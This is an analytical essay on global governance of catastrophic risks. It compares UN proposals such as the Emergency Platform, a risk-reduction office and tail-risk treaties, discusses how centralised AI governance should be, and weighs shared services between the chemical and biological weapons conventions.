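Governments have done much more about asteroids than about super-volcanic eruptions, although the eruptions are more frequent. Rhodes and Kemp estimate about one super-volcanic eruption every 17,000 years, and one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand. Astronomers share observations through the warning network, space agencies plan deflection missions together, and the UN's space office provides the planning group with a permanent secretariat. No global organization has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and countries do not use the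 same alert levels. A network links 80 volcano observatories in 33 countries, but mainly to exchange information. One likely reason for the difference is that a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. When the Global Priorities Project reviewed the subject in 2017, no treaty had been designed to govern it. Some campaigners wanted the Convention on Biological Diversity to govern it, but that treaty covers only one of the many things geoengineering could affect, and the United States is not a party. The Project expected UNEP to become responsible for the subject.

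In 2019 no international law dealt directly with the development of AI that matches human abilities, and companies and researchers largely regulated themselves. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel studies risks but cannot inspect companies or set rules. Talks on autonomous weapons had produced no rules when Rhodes and Kemp wrote, and have still not led to a binding treaty.

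The largest gap may be in planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. A nuclear war, a super-volcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact could darken the sky, cool the planet and ruin harvests. The nuclear institutions concentrate on preventing a war and the asteroid groups on preventing an impact, but neither plans how to feed people afterwards. That task would fall to the UN's general disaster system, which was built for smaller events. The Sendai Framework, the set of voluntary targets that UNDRR oversees, deals mainly with natural hazards well below the catastrophic scale. UNDRR has begun to study larger ones, and its *Hazards with escalation potential* identifies hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes because they affect many systems at once and overwhelm normal responses.

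The Global Priorities Project offers a general reason for this pattern. Prevention depends on how each danger arises, so keeping track of uranium does not help prevent an epidemic. The consequences are more alike, so the same food stocks or emergency plans could help after several kinds of disaster. An umbrella body would therefore have more shared work in coping with catastrophes than in preventing them, but the agencies with the most money and legal power mostly work on prevention.

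### The Emergency Platform

The most prominent recent proposal, António Guterres's "Emergency Platform", concerned the response to a crisis. He suggested it in 2021 and set out the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and spreads from one sector to others. His examples were the COVID-19 pandemic and the rise in living costs in 2022.

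The platform would have been a set of procedures, with no permanent staff or headquarters. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to start it. He would first have consulted the Assembly's president, the governments concerned and the relevant agencies, then weighed how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was and whether an existing body could handle it. Agencies would have lent staff from a list drawn up in advance. The platform would have run for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could have extended.

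If a giant eruption had ruined harvests, for example, the Secretary-General could have brought together food agencies, the World Bank, grain exporters and shipping companies within days. He could have asked countries to promise not to ban food exports and publicized any broken promises, but he could not have stopped a government from imposing a ban.

His authority over the UN's own agencies would have been limited as well. They were supposed to report to him on their part in the response while remaining "fully accountable" to their own governing bodies. If he and an agency's board had disagreed, the agency's head would probably have followed the board, which controls the budget.

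In a year without a shock, the platform would have consisted of written procedures, a staff list and some agreements between agencies. These would still have been of some use, because Guterres had to improvise in 2022. That April he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, which the General Assembly welcomed in May. He was able to do this without standing authority, so the platform's main advantage would have been speed.

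The proposal's list of possible shocks includes pandemics, biological agents, cyberattacks, a major event in outer space and unforeseen risks, but it does not name nuclear war.

Governments liked the general idea but asked who would start the platform, who would take part and who would pay. They also worried that it would duplicate existing work. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, kept very little of the plan. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* quotes the passage, which asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities". It mentions neither a platform nor a standing authority, and it protects the role of every agency that already handles emergencies.

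The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), published just before the Pact, predicted that disputes over authority, resources and the political climate would outlast the negotiations. The follow-up has been modest so far. By mid-2025 the UN had set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper with definitions and a map of existing mechanisms. The Secretary-General's office planned to consult governments late that year.

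In June 2026, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) assessed progress on this part of the Pact with four indicators, all sums of money. Grants from the Pandemic Fund had risen from $547 million to $885 million, but money for humanitarian crises had fallen from $37.1 billion in 2024 to $27.6 billion in 2025. Funding affects how well the world could respond, but these figures do not show whether the UN could organize a response faster than in 2022. Governments assessed the Pact again on 14 July and looked to a formal review in 2028 as a chance to turn its promises into measurable results (IISD, 2026).

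### An office, a panel or a treaty

Other proposals would create a permanent institution. The Global Priorities Project suggested a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, which would support research, put researchers in touch with the right parts of the UN and warn of new dangers. It would begin as a team inside an existing body, such as the UN's disaster or humanitarian office, and might become independent later.

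The office was a minor part of that report, which started with 107 ideas for reducing existential risk and ended with three recommendations: rules for geoengineering research, planning for engineered pandemics, and more international attention to existential risk. The office was one of five ways to attract that attention. According to the report, it would need steady funding and a government to champion it, and would have to assure other agencies that it would not take their money. The report also warns that a weak office could do harm, because other agencies might feel that catastrophic risks were no longer their problem even though the office could do little about them.

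Four years later The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, put forward a similar plan. Its *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) reproduces an open letter asking Guterres to support a UN Office on Strategic Threats, which would gather information on long-term threats to human survival, study how they might interact and coordinate research. The letter's immediate request was only for a General Assembly resolution ordering a feasibility study. Its supporters' list of threats was unusually long, ranging from nuclear escalation to a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field and accidents at particle accelerators. An office covering all of them would need many kinds of expertise or have to rely on specialists elsewhere.

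A third idea is a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research. *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, a post on an online forum, proposes that such a panel review the science of all catastrophic risks and recommend policies. The climate panel avoids telling governments what to do, so a panel that made recommendations could face more resistance. According to the post, nobody was known to be working to set it up.

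Rhodes and Kemp recommend studying "tail risk treaties", which would require governments to act quickly when warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. A climate treaty of this kind might automatically tighten emission limits if an ice sheet began losing mass faster than an agreed rate. Governments would negotiate the response before they knew exactly who would bear the cost. But they could still refuse to carry it out, and some catastrophes give no clear warning. Rhodes and Kemp also want the UN to improve its foresight and coordination.

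Representing future generations is a less direct approach. Campaigners wanted governments at Rio+20 to create an ombudsman for future generations under the Secretary-General. Governments rejected this idea and also kept UNEP a programme.

| Proposal | First year | Effect on existing bodies | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Platform | Procedures and a staff list, or a response if a shock occurred | Coordinates them temporarily | Coordination |
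| Office of Existential Risk Reduction | A small team inside an existing UN office | Adds a unit that coordinates | Coordination |
| Office on Strategic Threats | A feasibility study | Adds an office that coordinates research | Coordination |
| Panel on all catastrophic risks | Probably recruiting experts and planning a first review | Adds a source of advice | Below the first rung |
| Tail risk treaties | Research into whether they could work | Add duties for governments | Below the first rung |
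| UN scientific panel on AI (created) | Work on an annual report | Adds a source of advice | Below the first rung |

The AI panel is the only one of these that governments have set up, and it covers a single danger. It is the kind of specialized body that an umbrella organization would be meant to bring together. Any new office would also need funding at a time when the UN is shrinking. Ponzio and colleagues report that members owed about $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, and that the UN's 2026 budget cut some 2,900 posts.

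### Does anyone want a full merger?

None of the proposals above calls for a full merger, which would put nuclear inspectors, epidemiologists and climate negotiators under one governing body. Even the independent office that the Global Priorities Project imagined would have left the IAEA, the OPCW and WHO as they were. More recent writing also stresses cooperation. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a review of the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report, describes a call for coordinated action at every level, from local communities to global institutions.

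Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl come closest to supporting consolidation. They argue that environmental and development problems were so closely connected in 1972 that the UN needed to consolidate its agencies, not just coordinate them. They accept that this was politically impossible, and their Global Environment Agency would cover only the environment.

These plans would mostly add a small office, a panel or a better procedure, and would leave the existing treaties and agencies in charge of their own subjects. An argument against merging all the catastrophic-risk regimes therefore does not count against any of them, though someone may have proposed such a merger elsewhere.

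The proposals also skip intermediate options. None suggests a joint secretariat for the chemical and biological weapons conventions, for example, though the two are natural candidates. Both cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and governments addressed both kinds of warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The OPCW has a scientific advisory board, while the biological convention depends on outside academies and research institutes for much of its scientific advice. The two conventions could share scientific reviews without giving anyone a new right to inspect laboratories.

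## Which lessons carry over to catastrophic risk?

Sharing scientific reviews between two weapons treaties would be a modest reform, like those governments accepted for the environment. But weapons, pandemics and AI differ from hazardous waste in ways that could change the result. Few writers have tested the comparison, and the most careful attempt is about AI.

### A comparison with AI

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether governments should create one organization to govern AI or leave it to many. They treated centralization as a matter of degree, with trade fairly centralized under the WTO and the environment much less so. They drew six considerations from the history of these and other regimes.

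| Consideration | For or against one central body | Main historical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of environmental treaties impose costs for travel, reporting and duplicate staff work |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
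| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved patent rules to the WTO, and campaigners moved a landmine ban to a new treaty |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements came together in the WTO, but only after decades |

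Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central environmental authority for turf wars, waste and contradictory policies. Their main example is the HFC conflict, but they leave out India's and China's opposition, which a central body would also have faced. They cite earlier scholarship on the cost of running many treaties but give no figures, and WEO advocates never provided any either.

The evidence that central bodies are slow is mixed. The Kyoto Protocol dealt with one problem, so its long wait for ratification shows that treaties can be slow with or without a central body. Trade talks are more relevant because a central body for AI would also have many members and a wide agenda. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 per cent in the Uruguay Round.

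They call a central organization brittle because it gives lobbyists a single target and may not adapt when the problem changes. If it fails, everything it covers suffers at once, whereas a system of many bodies fails completely only if all of them fail together. They concede that expiry dates or regular renegotiation could reduce this danger.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it could block better efforts. They advise governments to check first whether existing bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate, and whether they fill gaps. They also acknowledge that the real obstacle might be rivalry between powerful states, which is close to Najam's argument about political will.

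In a later article, *Fragmentation and the Future*, the same three researchers applied these considerations to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and it has, though that doesn't show that fragmented rules work well. In 2024 a UN advisory body asked for a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", according to Computer Weekly's *UN body urges ‘globally inclusive and distributed’ AI governance*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries building incompatible rules.

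Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, use climate policy to argue against a new central body. Governments spent decades seeking a single global deal, failed at Copenhagen in 2009, and then encouraged companies and local governments to act on their own. Roberts and colleagues want existing AI bodies to develop similarly, by sharing information, aligning their targets and settling conflicts. They accept that states compete more over AI, which could make cooperation harder. But climate policy never became fully decentralized, since governments concluded the Paris Agreement under the central climate convention. Its history is therefore better evidence for combining central and separate action than for relying on separate action alone.

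Advocates of a central AI body tend to choose other precedents. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang draws on nuclear inspection, civil aviation and the physics laboratory CERN to propose a world organization for AI. Governments created those bodies, so the comparison leaves out failed attempts such as the WEO. Together First's *How to save the world* (2019), a study of past reform attempts, found that governance varies so much between catastrophic risks that the remedies must vary too.

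### Where the risks are alike

Catastrophic-risk treaties are as independent as environmental ones, and the dangers they cover also overlap. Feakes (1999), who drew on 16 months inside the OPCW for *The Future BTWC Organisation*, pointed out that nobody may know at first whether an attack was chemical or biological, so a government might ask for an investigation under both treaties.

Governments also argue about money much as they did over UNEP. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating two new mechanisms, one to review science and one to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes a dispute over the fund for the second mechanism. India recalled that the fund was first supposed to rely on members' dues, but negotiators switched to voluntary contributions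 in search of consensus. UNEP's supporters had to settle for a similar arrangement. The Netherlands wanted the EU to be able to contribute, but the United States objected to money from donors that are not parties to the convention.

Cities also compete to host these bodies. Around 2000, governments expected to create an agency to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and both Geneva and The Hague wanted it. Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to become home of new biological weapons agency* reports that Switzerland offered five years without rent, free furniture and parking, and an interest-free loan for a building. In the early 1990s, the Swiss had assumed that Geneva would get the chemical weapons organization, but it went to The Hague. The UN's *Working paper on the seat of the organization* (2000) contains the Dutch bid, and the UN's *Working paper on the Seat of the Organization* (2001) contains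 further Swiss answers from April 2001. The talks collapsed later that year, and the agency was never created.

### Where they differ

Secrecy is the clearest difference. In the OPCW's first 18 months, governments classified 93 per cent of the pages they submitted about their chemicals and facilities, mostly at the two highest levels. Feakes reports that handling this material put a significant strain on staff. A merged secretariat would have to keep most of it from staff who worked on other treaties, and so would lose much of the benefit of merging.

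Environmental treaties also differ in membership, but states outside a treaty pose a greater problem when the treaty covers weapons. Only citizens of member states may work for the OPCW. North Korea belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention but not to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A staff serving both conventions would have to exclude North Koreans, even though their country belongs to the biological one, or admit them to an organization their country has refused to join.

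Catastrophes are also too rare for governments to learn much from them. Schneider could compare factories' HFC-23 output with and without carbon credits. But if a danger had a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and a new organization halved it, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 60 per cent to 78 per cent. Fifty quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the organization worked. CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. This may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

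*UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks*, a book chapter, recommends more research on rare risks and how they are connected, to inform the General Assembly and the relevant agencies. An umbrella body could organize this research without authority over the treaties.

Speed matters more for some of these dangers than for most environmental ones. In August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the chair of the biological weapons talks, pointed to reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that measures the 2027 review conference only starts might not take effect until the next one, in 2032. A central body could direct the response to an outbreak quickly, but a small group of willing countries may be faster at writing rules for a new technology, so the need for speed does not clearly favour a central body.

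Some dangers have almost no institutions to merge, whereas WEO advocates could point to hundreds of existing treaties. For cyberwarfare, Rhodes and Kemp found only a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an agreement among six countries. Merging the nuclear, chemical and biological bodies would not fill this gap.

### Full merger

The environmental record is a strong argument against fully merging catastrophic-risk regimes, and most of the differences between the two fields would make a merger even harder. Governments would have to amend several treaties, decide who may vote on rules that bind only some members, and persuade military powers to share secrets with a larger organization. The benefit would probably be small, because preventing each of these dangers takes such different work.

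A merged body could move money towards the most neglected danger, which separate bodies cannot do. But the governments that pay for nuclear inspections want their money spent on that work, and they could refuse to fund anything else.

### Joint services for two weapons treaties

Shared services are more promising. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are a fair test of them because the two already overlap. Their members could try the steps that the parties to the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) conventions took.

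The BRS secretariats were already in Geneva when they merged, apart from the Rotterdam Convention's office in Rome. The OPCW, however, is in The Hague, while the biological convention's support unit is in Geneva. Moving either would revive the old rivalry, and the Dutch government's *Chemical Weapons* describes the OPCW as one of the cornerstones of Dutch foreign policy. Officials from the two cities and Vienna met in 2013 to discuss closer cooperation (OPCW, 2013), but they represented the hosts, not the treaties. Distance would rule out a single office but not shared services. Geneva and Rome had run the Rotterdam secretariat together since 1998 and made a joint bid to keep it, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva and Rome win seat of chemicals treaty*.

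Next, the BRS parties set up a joint working group to draft a common text. The weapons treaties' members could do the same, but they would probably work slowly. A group on the biological convention alone had already spent 50 working days on substance when it met in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by the end of that month delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report. Any country can still reject the whole text at the last session, due to open on 7 December. Delegates who cannot yet agree on small institutions for the biological convention are unlikely to start a second negotiation about sharing the OPCW's institutions.

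The plan would probably fail when each treaty's members had to adopt matching decisions. The OPCW's members can vote if they fail to reach consensus, but the biological working group can act only by consensus. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of its work in recent sessions, and the United States also held up several passages in August.

The BRS parties held three special conferences at once in Bali, but the biological convention's members have been unable to agree on holding one. In December 2024 a single country objected to recommending a special conference to set up the two new mechanisms, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

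Treaty law would be less of an obstacle. Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* notes that a review conference created the biological support unit in 2006. A later conference could therefore transfer some of the unit's tasks without amending the convention, provided that the OPCW's members agreed to take them on.

Appointing a joint head and pooling staff would be much harder. UNEP already employed most of the BRS staff, whereas the UN employs the biological unit's staff and the OPCW is a separate organization that employs its own. According to Feakes, regional groups bargain over the OPCW's senior posts, and even some mid-level vacancies set off intense lobbying. Sharing those posts with a second treaty would reopen the bargaining, on top of the problems with secrecy and nationality.

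The BRS parties also promised to spend their savings on work in developing countries. There would be almost nothing to save here, because abolishing the whole biological unit would cut the two bodies' combined staff by less than 1 per cent.

The biological convention would instead benefit from the OPCW's experience. In 1999 the OPCW spent 44 per cent of its budget on administration, and training one inspector cost about $49,000. Feakes suggested that a biological agency could adapt the OPCW's inspection manual, buy the same document system once it was shown to work, and choose simpler secrecy rules. These steps would save money, but only if governments first agreed to have biological inspectors.

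Chemical and biological arms control already share one service, because the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks with either kind of weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reports on the experts and laboratories that countries have nominated for these investigations. Governments could train these experts together or commission joint reviews on toxins without appointing a joint head or opening secret files.

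If the current talks fail, governments may turn to other forums. In 2020 Kazakhstan proposed a new biological safety agency that would answer to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Law's *Biological weapons*. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates have wondered about using a different forum, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. Since the Protocol covers both chemical and biological weapons, using it could bring the two subjects closer together. But it has no secretariat, so someone would have to set one up.

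### A coordinating platform

A coordinating platform would avoid most of these problems, because each agency would keep its own members, money and secrets. The General Assembly could create one by resolution, as it created UNEP.

The EMG's history shows that agencies could attend a platform's meetings and then carry on as before. They would have more reason to cooperate in an emergency, when each would need information from the others, than in quiet years, when they need to prepare. The platform would therefore need to offer them an incentive, such as money for joint exercises.

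A platform's most useful task is probably planning for risks that no existing agency covers. Paying for plans to feed people after a super-volcanic eruption, for example, would take little away from any existing agency. The platform could also extend the checks that Cihon and colleagues proposed for AI to all catastrophic risks, and publish a list of dangers for which nobody is responsible.

### The case for an umbrella body

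Governments refused to create a WEO, but that does not show it would have been useless. The HFC conflict was the best argument for one, and catastrophic risks could produce worse conflicts of the same kind. Solar geoengineering, for example, might damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall away from farmland. A climate body might welcome it while other bodies had good reason to object, and no existing institution could settle the dispute. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* describes cooperation as still "fragmented and siloed" while the risks become more interdependent.

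The stakes also justify paying for a small chance of success. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would cause about 800 million deaths. If an office costing $50 million a year reduced the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by one in a million, it would save 800 lives a year on average, at about $62,500 each. Many governments pay more than that to prevent a death on the roads.

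This is a good argument for research and planning, but the one-in-a-million figure is a guess that nobody could check, because catastrophes are so rare. A badly designed office might also increase the danger. The argument also supports any measure that might reduce the risk, so it gives no reason to choose an umbrella body over more staff for the biological convention. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) lists a Global Environment Agency and a Global Resilience Council as separate ideas, alongside looser ones such as climate clubs.

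### The case against

Opponents can reply that a weak umbrella body would be worse than none. Governments would probably deny it power over the treaties, as they did with the environment, but could then claim to have dealt with catastrophic risk. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the public failure of a central institution could discredit later proposals. Governments would have had time to notice and correct such a failure with the environment, but they might not have that time with an engineered pandemic.

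The political climate strengthens this case. Chatham House points to spending cuts, American withdrawals from international organizations, and the UN's habit of seeking consensus, which tends to weaken agreements. A body founded now would probably start with little money and a vague mandate, and governments might leave it that way for decades, as they did with UNEP.

This objection is strongest against a body that would replace existing treaties or absorb their staff. It is weaker against a small office that works on the gaps, because the nuclear inspectors and WHO's doctors would still be doing their jobs if that office failed.
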